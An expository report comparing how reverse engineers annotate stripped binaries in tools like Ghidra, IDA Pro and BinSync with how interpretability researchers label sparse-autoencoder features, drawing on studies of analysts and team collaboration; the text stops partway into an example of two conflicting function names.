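# Shared annotation in binary reverse engineering and neural network interpretability

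## What analysts write down about a binary and about a network

Binary reverse engineering means finding out what a compiled program does without its source code. Neural network interpretability means finding out how a trained network gets from its input to its output. Both fields study something that works but comes with almost no explanation. People make slow progress, one small part at a time, so they write down what they find. A reverse engineer records names, types and comments. An interpretability researcher records short descriptions of a network's parts and groups the parts that seem to belong together. This report calls each of these additions an annotation, and anyone who studies a program or network this way an analyst.

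In the informal note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a neural network to a compiled program. The network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, correspond to the program's machine code, and its architecture corresponds to the virtual machine that runs the code. Olah thinks the analogy goes deep, but it covers the objects being studied, not the notes analysts make about them. Reverse engineers have tools that let one person build on another's notes about a program. Whether notes on a network can accumulate in the same way depends a good deal on what each note is attached to.

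### A function gets a name

Programmers write source code in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor executes. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026), a survey of 66 studies, lists variable types, function boundaries and control structures among the things that compilation discards. The names of functions and global variables may survive in a symbol table, which lists them with their addresses, until the developer strips the binary by deleting that table and any debugging information. An analyst reading a stripped binary starts with a disassembler, which prints each instruction as a line of text. Most then use a decompiler such as IDA Pro, Ghidra or Binary Ninja, which infers functions, types and loops from the instructions and prints code resembling C.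 The decompiler cannot recover the names. *SK2Decompile* (2025) shows one function decompiled with and without symbols, and calls to routines such as `deadlock_search` and `change_victim` in the first version appear in the second as calls to `sub_FFB80` and `sub_100390`, placeholders that the tool builds from memory addresses.

The tool stores the analyst's annotations in a project database, a file or server that also holds the binary and everyone else's annotations. In IDA Pro, the database contains names, comments, function boundaries and types, along with a copy of the program's bytes, according to *Igor’s tip of the week #174* from Hex-Rays, the company that makes IDA. After loading a program, IDA no longer needs the original file, and the analyst's changes never alter it, according to Hex-Rays' *Basic Usage*.

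Suppose an analyst opens a stripped Windows program that receives data over a network. Ghidra, a free reverse-engineering suite from the US National Security Agency, finds an unnamed function at address 140001a30 (in base 16) and calls it `FUN_140001a30`. Ghidra gives the function's two arguments the types `undefined8` and `undefined4`, meaning eight bytes and four bytes of unknown kind. The code steps through a block of memory one byte at a time, combines each byte with a running value, and uses the result to pick an entry from a table of 256 numbers. Ciphers often work like this, so the analyst renames the function `decrypt_packet`. She retypes the first argument as a pointer to bytes and the second as a length, and the decompiler now prints `buf[i]` where it had printed arithmetic on an unknown number. But the function never writes anything back to the memory it supposedly decrypts, so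 she notes this in a comment with a question mark.

Two weeks later a colleague looks at the table and recognises its second entry, 77073096, from the standard table for CRC-32, a checksum that detects transmission errors. The calling code compares the function's result with the last four bytes of the packet, which is consistent with a checksum. He renames the function `crc32_packet` and deletes the question.

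Ghidra displays a function's name wherever the program refers to its address, so the guess `decrypt_packet` appeared in every caller, while the comment expressing doubt sat inside the function, where few people would see it. A third analyst may by then have written "plaintext from here on" in one of the callers, and renaming the function does not change that comment. Hex-Rays' *Igor's tip of the week #43* has a small real example. Igor annotates a function that copies bytes from `a2` to `a1` until it reaches a zero, realises that it is `strcpy`, the C library's routine for copying text, and renames everything. The earlier comments still mention `a1` and `a2` until somebody fixes them by hand. The same tip advises people who cannot think of a good name to put their theory in a comment, which would have been safer for the packet function.

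To judge how far to trust a name, a later reader needs to know who or what made the annotation, when, and on what evidence. Ghidra records part of this. Each label (any name tied to an address) has a source, which shows whether the name was typed by a user, imported, produced by automatic analysis or assigned by default. The label history lists each change with the user and the date, and Ghidra's *Class CommentHistory* does the same for comments. The label history has no column for evidence, so a reader can learn that a colleague changed `decrypt_packet` to `crc32_packet` on a certain day, but not that a table entry persuaded him to do so.

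### A feature gets a label

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of one. Each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A neuron is one position in this list. The obvious way to annotate a network is to label each neuron, as reverse engineers label each function. The analyst finds the texts on which the neuron's activation is highest and writes down what they have in common.

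Analysts can sometimes name a single neuron by what it responds to. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Gurnee and colleagues in which single neurons responded to French text or to program code. Switching off one French neuron raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion, so a neuron with a clear name may still matter little to a larger model. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that single-meaning neurons can occur in the same layer as polysemantic ones.

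The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has dimensions. Two properties can share one number if the network stores the first as a positive value and the second as a negative one. If both are rare, they seldom occur together, and a rule that reads the positive and negative parts separately recovers each of them almost perfectly. Any linear rule misses at least half of the variation in each. Shi and colleagues give a second explanation. A network may give every property its own direction, with no overlap, and still have polysemantic neurons because each direction runs across several neurons. Under either explanation, the thing to name is a direction in activation space.

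A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild another network's activations from a few active units at a time. In the notation of *Signal in the Noise* (2025), lightly simplified, it computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Here $a$ is the list of $m$ activations at one layer for one token. The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ has $d$ rows and $m$ columns, where $d$ is much larger than $m$. Each row acts as a detector: it takes a weighted sum of the activations, and $b_{enc}$ adds an offset to each sum. The function $\sigma$ sets weak results to zero, which leaves $f$, a list of $d$ numbers that are mostly zeros. The decoder matrix $W_{dec}$ has $m$ rows and $d$ columns. Column $i$ is the direction that unit $i$ stands for, and the decoder adds up the columns of the active units, each in proportion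 to its activation, plus an offset $b_{dec}$. The result, $\hat{a}$, should be close to $a$. In the original recipe, training minimises

$$\|a-\hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f\|_1$$

where the first term measures the rebuilding error, the second adds up the sizes of the entries in $f$, and $\lambda$ sets the price of using more units. Some later designs drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest entries.

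Each of the $d$ units is called a feature in feature browsers and many papers, and the trained set of units is called a dictionary. Shi and colleagues prefer "latent", because nobody has established that the units are the properties the network itself uses. This caution matters most when counting features, because the researcher picks $d$ before training. The developers of one large public collection of dictionaries noted that 30 million units would not show that a model has 30 million features.

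A transcoder is a dictionary that takes the input to one of the network's sublayers and learns to reproduce that sublayer's output through a few active features. This makes links between features easy to calculate. When a later feature is active, an earlier feature's direct contribution to it is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed number, the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder column and the later feature's encoder row. Researchers draw these links as attribution graphs, which show the features that contributed to one output on one prompt. They annotate the graphs by merging related features into groups called supernodes. As Shi and colleagues point out, the fixed number in each link is a property of the transcoder. It describes the network only to the extent that the transcoder reproduces the sublayer accurately.

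In another invented example, a researcher is studying feature 20,511 in a dictionary of 32,768 features. The number is even less informative than `FUN_140001a30`, which at least included a location. She looks at the texts on which the feature is most active and finds "a 40 km detour", "six feet of snow" and "12 litres of". She then writes a label, a short description of the feature in ordinary language, and chooses "units of measurement". When she tries new sentences, the feature is inactive on "the metre is a unit of length" and active on "three loaves", so she changes the label to "a number with the thing it counts".

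Dictionaries can have millions of features, too many to label by hand, according to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Language models now write most labels. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains that the public feature browser showed each feature's top activating texts to GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 and asked what the feature was about. The research group EleutherAI also automated the researcher's second step, by treating each label as a classifier that must predict, from the label alone, whether the feature is active on a given text.

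Neuronpedia records which language model wrote a label and by what method, including how many tokens of context the model saw. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled feature 1802 of a dictionary at layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B with the single word "inclusion". This provenance is better than Ghidra's in one respect, because a reader can find out what kind of evidence the label was based on. However, the method is the same for every feature, and the record includes no doubts like those the first analyst left in her comment.

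### Addresses and index numbers

Everyone who opens the same binary finds the same instructions at the same addresses, so a note attached to an address refers to the same code for all of them. The operating system may load the program at a different place each time it runs, but each function stays the same distance from the program's start. *Ghidra scripts*, a page for people who reverse engineer the online game Final Fantasy XIV, gives the example of a location at 7FF6DDEAD480 in the running game, which is 1A0D480 past the program's start. Adding that distance to 140000000, the default starting address for 64-bit Windows programs, gives 141A0D480, the address of the same spot in the database of anyone with that version of the game. The project can therefore keep its names in one file and let a script apply them for everybody. Analysts may still disagree about where a function ends, since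 the tool has to infer its boundaries.

A feature's index has meaning only within the dictionary whose training produced it. Neuronpedia therefore identifies a feature by model, dictionary and index together, as in its example of feature 650 in one dictionary for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, observe that the units "have no inherent ordering", so shuffling the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns in the same way changes the numbering but leaves the dictionary otherwise the same. Renumbering alone would be a minor problem, but a dictionary trained from a different random start often contains different features too. In the paper's largest test, only 30% of features had a counterpart.

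Developers save a network's weights during training and at the end of it, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. Neuron 500 of layer 6 is the same neuron for everyone who downloads the same checkpoint, but probably nobody can name what it does. The interpretability researcher therefore has to choose between a unit with a stable address and an unclear meaning, and a unit with a clearer meaning whose address applies only within a particular dictionary. In a binary, a function has both a stable address and a purpose that the reverse engineer can name.

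Analysts can still share notes on features. While everyone uses one released dictionary on one checkpoint, a feature's index works as well as an address. Sharing becomes difficult when somebody trains a better dictionary or the developer updates the model, and both happen often. A new version of a program also moves functions to new addresses, but analysts can still find many of those functions.

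### What an accumulating record needs

Notes by many people can build into a shared record only if they are attached to something stable, are correct, can be merged, and help the people who read them. The relevant kinds of evidence differ for each condition.

Researchers can measure how stable notes are by matching the parts of two versions of a program, or of two dictionaries for the same network, and counting the notes that carry over to the correct part. Genome databases provide a longer record, because their curators have been moving notes to revised sequences for decades.

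Notes on binaries are easier to check than notes on networks. A researcher can compile a program from available source code, strip the binary, and compare an analyst's names with the originals, although Abusabha and Hwang still count the lack of reliable ground truth among the main problems in decompilation research. A trained network has no source code to compare with, so tests of labels measure how well a label predicts a feature's activity. A good score can mislead. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which dictionaries whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Genome databases are also relevant because they contain errors that people copied from one entry to the next.

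Evidence on how annotations are merged comes from interviews with reverse-engineering teams and from the records of deployed tools. Neuronpedia's launch post, *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research*, compared its purpose to that of the internet platforms that helped researchers collaborate on the human genome. The site lets people vote on labels, comment and make lists. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reported more than 50 million explanations for more than 60 million features and similar units, across 11 models, as of March 2025. People can have read hardly any of these explanations, so there can have been few disagreements between readers to resolve.

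*The IDA Pro Book* says that good names, types and comments help analysts remember their own work and greatly help others who take it up. Most reverse engineers would probably agree, but this is a practitioner's judgement, and counting the notes or checking their accuracy does not settle it. A correct label such as "Inclusion" may be of no use to anyone, and a wrong name such as `decrypt_packet` can slow a reader down more than a missing name would. Observing analysts at work shows which notes they look at. Testing whether the notes make them faster or more often correct requires giving the notes to one group and withholding them from another.

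## Observing reverse engineers as they form and revise hypotheses

A project database contains the names and comments that analysts kept, but little about how they arrived at them. To find that out, researchers have had to study the work, either by watching analysts use their own tools or by building a tool that logs what they do.

In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2020) interviewed 16 reverse engineers about a program each had recently worked on. All 16 had at least three years' experience and rated their own skill at three or more out of five. During the interview they reopened their tools and repeated the original steps, and all but one shared their screen. The interviewer, who had six years of professional reverse engineering experience, kept asking why they had made a decision, what they suspected and how they had checked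 it. The sessions lasted 70 minutes on average, whereas the original work had taken from several hours to several weeks. Because participants already knew the answer, they probably left out some wrong turns, even though the interviewer encouraged them to include these.

### Reading first, running later

Votipka and colleagues divide the work into three phases, which are overview, sub-component scanning and focused experimentation. In the overview, analysts look for the parts of the program that deserve attention. Fifteen of the 16 analysts listed the program's strings (the text it contains) and API calls (requests to operating system or library routines). Seven ran the program to see how it behaved. One participant saw a pop-up about the limits of the free version, noticed nowhere to type an access code, and guessed that the program checked the licence over the web. He then searched the disassembly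 for the pop-up's text because he expected the check to be nearby.

In sub-component scanning, analysts skim the functions they have picked out and look for beacons, familiar patterns that suggest what the code does before they read it line by line. Fifteen participants used API calls and strings as beacons, 13 used the arrangement of loops and branches, 11 used constants, and 11 used variable names. A malware analyst recognised the web addresses of Microsoft, Google and Bing in one function, then saw API calls that make a web request and a comparison that determined the function's return value. He concluded that the malware was checking for an internet connection, because he had seen other malware do the same.

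Reverse engineers reject some hypotheses at this stage. One participant suspected that a program could read a piece of memory before anything had written to it. He followed the four paths through the function that was supposed to fill the memory. Two wrote to it. The other two returned −1, which makes the program exit, so he dropped the idea.

Analysts with a specific question move to focused experimentation, which usually means running the code. Thirteen participants did this, 12 of them in a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program and shows the contents of its memory. Eight rewrote part of the program in a higher-level language and compared the outputs. Nine read line by line when only a few lines mattered or when running the program would have taken too much preparation. One of them was examining software from a cheap camera and would have needed an emulator to run it. The interviewer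 saw nobody read more than 50 lines this way. The answers lead to new questions, and analysts return to scanning.

Analysts therefore mostly read the program in the first two phases and mostly run it in the third, but switching tools is awkward. Fourteen participants had to transfer addresses or values by hand between the disassembler and the debugger, and four kept the two open side by side. One kept to reading because he found the switch daunting. Findings from the debugger enter the project database only if the analyst, or a tool that connects the two, adds them.

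### One hypothesis from first sight to revision

Bryant (2012), in *Understanding How Reverse Engineers Make Sense of Programs from Assembly Language Representations*, had earlier described the whole process of reverse engineering as sensemaking, in which a person builds a mental model of a program by alternating between reasoning and searching for information. In this account, an analyst sets a goal, plans how to reach it and carries out part of the plan. The analyst then interprets what the tools display, adds it to what they know, and uses that knowledge and their experience of other programs to form a new hypothesis and plan.

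Bryant developed the model from a case study of one person, interviews with experts, and observation of four people working on Angler. Angler is a "crackme", a practice program that accepts a user name and a serial number and reports success only if they match. The participants had to work out the rule and describe a program that would produce a valid serial number for any name. They averaged 1.5 years of reverse engineering experience, and none finished in the time allowed. Bryant describes in detail how one of them, whom he calls Participant C, worked through a hypothesis in several steps.

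C saw the text "Cyclops" and wondered whether it came from inside the program or from a file. C opened FileMon, a tool that lists the files a program uses, and then found the program's strings in IDA. C followed IDA's cross-references, which list where the code refers to a string, to a function that seemed to set up a dialog window, and named it `initializeDialog`. Later C noticed a call after this function to `GetDlgItem`, a Windows routine that fetches one element of a dialog. C looked up the routine in Microsoft's documentation, set breakpoints (places where the debugger pauses the program) and ran the code. A message box appeared, but the program was not waiting for input at that point. C reasoned that a separate event handler must respond when the user presses a button, and went looking for it.

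| Step | What C did | What the IDA database keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Saw the text "Cyclops" | The string and its cross-references, which IDA finds by itself |
| Guess | Supposed that the text came from the program or from a file | Nothing, unless C writes a comment |
| First check | Looked at file activity in FileMon, then followed the cross-references | Nothing about the check |
| Provisional name | Called the function `initializeDialog` | The name |
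| Test | Set breakpoints and ran the program | Nothing about the result, unless C writes a comment |
| Revision | Decided that an event handler elsewhere must deal with the button | Nothing until C finds and names the handler |

Bryant's account of the session doesn't mention C adding a comment or renaming the function. A colleague who opened the database would see `initializeDialog` but wouldn't learn that C chose the name before running the code, or what the run showed. C also spent some time looking for where the program kept the picture for its window and gave up, and the next person could easily repeat that search.

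Stronger evidence for a guess may also leave no trace in the database. One of Votipka's participants thought a piece of malware used Blowfish, a well-known cipher. He downloaded an open-source version, compared its structure with the function in the malware, and ran both on a file of zeros to check whether the malware's authors had modified the cipher. If he had named the function `blowfish` before the test, its success would have given him no reason to change the name, although a colleague should trust the name much more afterwards.

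Bryant's interviews with experts help explain why analysts record so little. They told him that once they understand a sequence of 100 or so instructions, they can give it a label such as "decryption routine" and then think of it as a single object. The label saves the analyst from working through the instructions again, even if the reasoning behind it isn't recorded. The experts also felt constant pressure to finish quickly, and ranked speed above understanding the program in great detail. They translate instructions into more readable code in their heads, on paper or in a text editor, so some of their intermediate results never enter the tool.

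### What fast solvers leave unread

People cannot report every glance, so for *RE-Mind*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022) built a web-based disassembler that recorded which code was on view. It used a restricted focus viewer, which blurred every basic block (a run of instructions with no branch in the middle) except the one under the mouse pointer. The tool logged which blocks each person uncovered and for how long, along with every comment and change of name. Seventy-two people completed two exercises, which took 272 hours in total. In each, they had to work out what made a program print a success message. One program was a small server that printed it on the third connection, and the other printed it after receiving a sorted list of at least four numbers.

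The researchers compared 33 "experts" with 39 "novices", but they defined the groups partly by speed. They counted everyone who finished within 172 minutes as an expert, because that was the time of the slowest person who claimed to reverse engineer often or usually. This definition partly explains why the experts averaged 92 minutes and the novices 340. Self-reported practice was still associated with speed. The people who reported the least practice averaged 301 minutes, and the three who reported the most averaged 40.

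The differences in what the two groups read are more informative. Only 94 of the 155 basic blocks in the two programs lay on the path to a solution. The median expert never opened 24 blocks, compared with six for the median novice. Experts dismissed about 22% of blocks after a single look of less than two seconds, compared with 7% for novices. Novices kept returning to code they had already seen, averaging 4,326 block visits against 1,368 for experts. Some of this contrast again follows from sorting people by speed, since people who revisit less also finish sooner. But it is consistent with what Votipka's participants did during scanning and with what experts told Bryant, that they ignore large parts of most programs.

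Mantovani and colleagues found no significant relation between the order in which people explored the functions and the time they took to reach a solution. Most people in both groups began at the program's main function and followed its calls, while some started at the success message and worked backwards. Only novices went through the functions one after another regardless of how they were connected.

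They also found little sign of the initial survey seen in studies of people reading source code, who typically look through 70% of the code in the first 30% of their time. Only 36% of the experts did this, compared with 69% of the novices. This seems to conflict with the overview phase in Votipka's account, but the web tool had no list of strings and no way to run the program, which were two of the main ways Votipka's participants got their overview. The programs were also small enough for people to manage without an overview.

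Both groups spent the most time on blocks that prepare the arguments for a function call. The researchers suggest this was probably because people stopped to work out which values the program was passing. A colleague's note on the type and meaning of each argument might save some of that time, but the participants in this study worked alone.

### Guesses written as source code

Burk, Pagani and colleagues (2022), in *Decomperson*, found a way to make analysts write their hypotheses down. In November 2020 they ran a 24-hour contest in which people received compiled programs and had to write source code that the compiler would turn into the same instructions. The contest website compiled each attempt and showed, usually within two seconds, where the result differed from the target. It measured similarity as

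$$J = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S \cup T|}$$

where $S$ is the set of lines of assembly code that the attempt produces and $T$ is the set in the target. If each has 100 lines and they share 80, there are 120 different lines in all and $J$ is 0.67. An exact match gives 1. This measure made up 60% of the score, hidden tests of the program's behaviour another 20%, and a bonus for an exact match the rest.

The 23 programs were in C, C++, Go, Rust and Swift. 188 people submitted 35,530 attempts, of which 25,951 compiled, and 91 people matched at least one program exactly. Because each attempt amounts to a hypothesis about how the programmer wrote the code, the log contains the wrong guesses in order, each with the differences that showed it was wrong. Project databases seldom keep such a record.

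Most edits were small. On average, an edit changed 47 characters and raised the similarity score by 1.5%, although edits were almost as likely to lower the score as to raise it. In the languages other than Swift, 82% of edits affected a single function, and a function that had just been edited had about an 80% chance of changing again in the next attempt. People usually began by writing an outline that had an empty or nearly empty version of each function, with the right argument types. They then worked on one function until it matched or they got stuck. Burk and colleagues equate the outline with Votipka's first two phases and the later work with focused experimentation. The website may have encouraged people to work on one function at a time by showing results for each function separately.

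Contestants tended to rename variables late, once they had a better idea of what the variables were for. This fits the advice to put an early theory in a comment and save the name for later. But names hardly affected the score, so contestants had little reason to hurry, and a few renamed variables in Go only in the hope that the compiler would produce different instructions. The log also contains a lot of work that had nothing to do with understanding the program. Of the successful contestants, 70% passed every behavioural test well before their exact match. On average, they spent 60% of their time passing the tests and the rest getting the compiler to produce the right instructions.

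### When analysts write names and comments

Of Votipka's 16 participants, 14 renamed variables, 14 took notes and eight reconstructed data structures. One explained that a call to the address `40F880` meant nothing to him, so he would rename it "read file" to know what the code was calling. Another could follow about two operations on a variable in his head and would probably write down anything longer. Both analysts wrote for their own benefit, though the new name would also have helped a colleague with the same database.

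Mantovani and colleagues checked whether such notes go with better performance. They reported averages of 24 comments, 19 changes to variable names and 12 changes to function names in the expert sessions, against 11, 7 and 2 for novices. It is unclear from their wording whether these figures are per session or totals for each group. If they are totals, the experts wrote fewer than one comment each. None of the differences was statistically significant, and they found no significant link between notes and performance. They suspect that a link would appear in larger programs, especially when several analysts of similar experience work together. This is plausible, since somebody who solves a small exercise alone in an hour or two can remember most of what they would write in a comment.

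Votipka and colleagues turned their observations into five guidelines for tools:

- Support each of the three phases, instead of leaving the analyst to combine the results of separate tools.
- Let analysts give input and see results next to the code it concerns.
- Move information between the disassembler and the debugger.
- Let analysts choose the method of analysis and how much accuracy to give up for readability or speed.
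- Make code more readable, by suggesting meanings where possible and by letting analysts change names, add notes and correct the decompiler.

The third guideline would help most with the missing evidence in the table above. A tool that connected the debugger to the disassembler could attach a test result to the function tested, though Votipka and colleagues do not propose this. They knew of no tool that supported complex analysis across the two. They also recommend, under the fifth guideline, that tools learn from analysts' annotations and apply them to similar code. This could save a great deal of repetition, but it would also copy a wrong name such as `decrypt_packet` to every similar function. Such a tool would need to distinguish guessed names from tested ones, and analysts rarely record the difference. Votipka and colleagues present the guidelines as proposals that still need validation.

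### Small samples and practice programs

Votipka and colleagues studied 16 people and stopped recruiting when further interviews produced no new themes. They could list the kinds of thing reverse engineers do, but not estimate how common each is. Their counts record who mentioned or demonstrated something, and a participant who did not mention taking notes may still take them. They also chose not to compare participants statistically. Everyone in the sample had several years' experience, so the study cannot show how beginners go wrong. Bryant's four participants are closer to beginners, but one spent much of the session lost in a Windows library without appearing to notice, which is better evidence about a person's first year in the field than about reverse engineering in general.

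Contests and exercises provide more participants and a complete log, but the task is artificial. Decomperson rewarded people for reproducing a function down to the last instruction, whereas Bryant's experts stop when they have answered the question they are paid to answer. Decomperson's programs also kept their function names, so the log contains almost nothing about how analysts name functions in a stripped binary. RE-Mind's programs had no function names, but participants had to work without a debugger or a decompiler, and the blurred code made quick glances harder. Mantovani and colleagues ask other researchers to treat their findings as hypotheses to confirm. Still, Votipka's participants, who were repeating professional work, and Burk's contestants, who were competing for prizes, both moved from the whole program to one part at a time.

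None of these researchers gave another analyst's names and comments to some participants but not others. A 2026 study of 48 analysts examined help from language models rather than from another analyst. The observations can explain why a database contains many names and few reasons, but they cannot show how much faster a second analyst would work with those names, or how often a wrong name would mislead. Teams that share a database offer the best chance to see one analyst use another's names.

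## Interviews with reverse-engineering teams and the databases they share

For *Investigating Collaboration in Software Reverse Engineering* (2022), a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, Allison Wong interviewed eight reverse engineers about working with colleagues. All eight worked for the US Department of Defense and had learned reverse engineering mainly on the job. Four had five years' experience and the others had 10 to 12. Wong asked each of them to recall a collaborative project, drew up a timeline of it with them, and went through the main decisions one by one, asking what had been difficult and how the team's tools had affected what they did. The interviews took place in November 2021 and lasted 50 to 100 minutes.

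### How a team divides up a program

Wong combined the eight accounts into one workflow. The team lead goes through the files, checks any earlier report from the client, and works out what the team needs to build an environment where the software runs normally. The lead then gives each analyst a component, considering their knowledge and interests. An average project needs no more than three people and a large one four or five, though one participant remembered a team of 12 on a high-profile project.

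Each analyst looks for functions that stand out and for details such as IP addresses, encryption keys and file names, much as Votipka's participants did. Analysts may pass clues they cannot use to teammates who can. For example, someone studying the encryption code may give an IP address to the colleague studying network traffic. Five of the eight participants in the team interviews were on teams that mainly developed exploits, and these teams need to understand a program only well enough to attack a weakness in it. The other three worked on design recovery, where the aim is to understand every component. Both kinds of team finish by writing a joint report, and the team lead goes back to the analyst if a section does not explain how they reached a conclusion.

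All of these teams worked close together, and one participant said the most common way to solve a problem was to look over a colleague's shoulder. A colleague who had met the problem before could often help within minutes. But unless somebody wrote the solution down, the next person with the same problem had to interrupt a colleague too. Getting help also depended on personalities. Participants described junior analysts who did not like to ask and senior ones who refused to share what they knew.

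### What the teams needed

Participants had trouble keeping records, avoiding duplicated work, handing work over, and keeping everyone on the same version of the files. One of the more experienced analysts thought that putting two people on the same problem was a waste nine times out of ten. Teams made an exception for major discoveries that changed their understanding of the whole system and needed checking. This is a sensible way to use scarce people, but it probably means that most names in a database have one author and no reviewer.

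Handover was difficult because a project for three to five people lasts about six months, and people leave and join during that time. If possible, the person leaving went through the team's findings with the newcomer. Even then, the newcomer might spend more time catching up than making progress, because every analyst takes notes differently. Some people repeated a colleague's analysis just to see how the colleague had reached a conclusion. This repetition is more likely when a database contains many names but few reasons for them.

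The teams met these needs with several separate tools:

| Tool | Who used it | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Jira, an issue tracker | Six participants reported frequent use | Showing who was working on which task and what they had finished |
| Confluence, a wiki | Five participants | Keeping notes and screenshots, which analysts later copied into the final report |
| Group chat | Wong gives no count | Asking whether anyone had seen an IP address, and searching old answers |
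| Ghidra Server | Four for daily work, two only to share files | Keeping names, comments and project files under version control |

The two participants in the last row kept using IDA Pro for disassembly and adopted Ghidra only to share projects. Wong does not describe how they moved their work between the two tools. Besides Ghidra, she knew of no disassembler at the time with shared projects built in, although IDA and Binary Ninja had plug-ins for sharing. Their willingness to add a second large program to their work suggests that they valued sharing a good deal.

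Teams found it harder to get people to keep the tracker and the wiki up to date. One participant said that the leads had to break old habits and enforce discipline. Another said that Ghidra Server did its job unobtrusively. This may be because analysts already rename functions for their own benefit, so using a shared database takes them very little extra effort. They have to write a wiki page separately, when they would rather move on to the next function.

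### Sending each change as it happens

Eagle and Vidas write in *Next Generation Collaborative Reversing with Ida Pro and CollabREate* that, before tools like CollabREate, people took turns with one database file or worked on separate copies and merged the differences by hand. IDA's database used a proprietary binary format that ordinary version-control software could not merge, and older versions of IDA could not open a database made with a newer one.

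In March 2005 Pedram Amini released IDA Sync, a plug-in that sent changes to a central server, which stored them and forwarded them to everyone else on the project, where the plug-in applied them automatically. Because IDA Sync sent only the changes, not the database file, people with different versions of IDA could work together. But it covered only certain operations, such as commenting and renaming, and only when people used the plug-in's own key combinations. If someone pressed IDA's usual key instead, or ran a script that renamed a hundred functions, those changes weren't sent to colleagues.

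CollabREate, which Eagle and Vidas presented in 2008, removed the need for special keys. From version 5.1, IDA notified plug-ins of most changes to a database, so CollabREate could detect an ordinary rename whether a person or a script had made it. Applying a colleague's change also triggered a notification, so CollabREate ignored notifications while applying other people's changes. Otherwise, it would have sent those changes back to the server as if they were new.

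The server could store changes in an SQL database and send people who joined late what they had missed. Without the database, it only forwarded changes as they happened. It also compared a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, to check that everyone had the same binary. Users could fork the project to try something drastic in a separate line of changes. They could also label the current state before a risky edit and return to it in a new fork, which was useful because IDA had no undo command.

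Users could also choose which kinds of change to publish and which to receive, and the server could restrict them further. In one of Eagle and Vidas's examples, an experienced analyst publishes changes but blocks everyone else's, while a novice publishes only comments. These settings protect good names from bad ones, but only by trusting or distrusting a person in general. A novice who correctly identified a checksum function could say so only in a comment, which the experienced analyst would not receive. IDArling, a later plug-in that Wong describes, also sends changes immediately but gives users less control over what they share.

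### Sharing when the work is ready

Live broadcast shows colleagues every guess as soon as somebody types it, whereas Ghidra Server lets the analyst decide when to share. With Ghidra Server, she checks out a file from the shared repository, works on her own copy and checks it in, which creates a new numbered version. If nobody has checked in another version in the meantime, hers becomes the next one. Otherwise, according to Ghidra's *Merge Program Files*, the server copies the latest version and applies her changes to that copy.

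Most changes merge automatically, because Ghidra treats two changes as a conflict only when both people made the same type of change in the same place. If one analyst renames a function and another changes its return type, Ghidra keeps both changes. If both create a data type with the same name, Ghidra keeps both and adds `.conflict` to the name of the one that arrived later. It shows the remaining conflicts one at a time, and whoever checks in last has to resolve them. Ghidra does not merge changes to the memory layout. An analyst who wants to add or remove a memory block must first lock the file so that nobody else can check it out.

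IDA users now have a similar system. Hex-Rays' *IDA Teams* (2023) described a setup in which every team connected to a dedicated server called Vault. According to Hex-Rays' *Git*, new projects have used Git by default since IDA 9.4. Git is the version-control system most software developers already use, so a team can keep its databases on GitHub or its own Git server. People can work offline and connect only to publish their changes or collect other people's. CollabREate's developers had listed offline work among the features they still wanted to add.

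Git cannot merge IDA's binary files by itself, so IDA does it. When an analyst pulls changes from the server, IDA compares her copy and the server's copy with their last common version to tell who changed what. If a function has its old name in her copy and a new one on the server, a colleague must have renamed it, and IDA can accept the new name. If the two copies have different new names, she has to choose. Hex-Rays expects this to happen rarely, since most everyday changes are in different places. Hex-Rays' *Working with Git* recommends committing small changes often and warning colleagues before renaming on a large scale.

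### Why BinSync shares facts and not files

Ghidra Server and IDA Teams are both designed for teams whose members all use the same tool. When members of Shellphish, a team that enters hacking competitions, began work on BinSync in 2021, about 70% of the team used IDA Pro, 20% used Binary Ninja, and the rest were split evenly between Ghidra and the decompiler angr. One of the developers recalls in Hex-Rays' *LLMs Have Reshaped How We Think About Decompilation and Collaboration* that this ruled out sharing IDA databases, and that they did not want to depend on a separate translation for each tool. Converting directly between four tools would take 12 one-way converters. A common format takes eight, one in and one out for each tool, and each further tool adds two.

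BinSync therefore "lifts" what an analyst has learned out of the tool and into a form that people can read and any tool can use. The tools may have different names for the same thing, such as `_WORD` and `uint16` for a 16-bit number, and BinSync translates between them. The BinSync documentation lists what it shares:

- function headers, meaning a function's name, arguments and types;
- stack variables, which are a function's local variables;
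- structs and enums, which are types that describe groups of fields and sets of named constants;
- comments.

Function names and argument types are things a person might add, and all good decompilers have them in common. Much of the rest of a database comes from the tool's own analysis of the binary, which each person's tool can repeat. An IDA database also depends on the version of IDA that made it, as Eagle and Vidas complained, whereas function names and argument types do not.

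Colleagues do not receive anything outside the list. Support has also varied between tools. According to the documentation, Ghidra users should expect little beyond names and comments. In an older release of BinSync, Ghidra users could receive the names their colleagues had assigned but could not share their own.

The other reason for BinSync's design was that some members of Shellphish were much better at reverse engineering than others, and the team did not want beginners and experts to overwrite each other's work. Each person records their changes on their own Git branch, a separate line of history, and other people choose which of those changes to merge into their own. BinSync saves each change as its own commit, so the team can also see how its work progressed. The developer could tell from a chart of the commits from one qualifying round when the team had slept.

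### Two names for one function

Suppose the two analysts in the earlier packet example were working at the same time. Ana names the function `decrypt_packet`, and Ben, who has recognised the CRC-32 table, names it `crc32_packet`.

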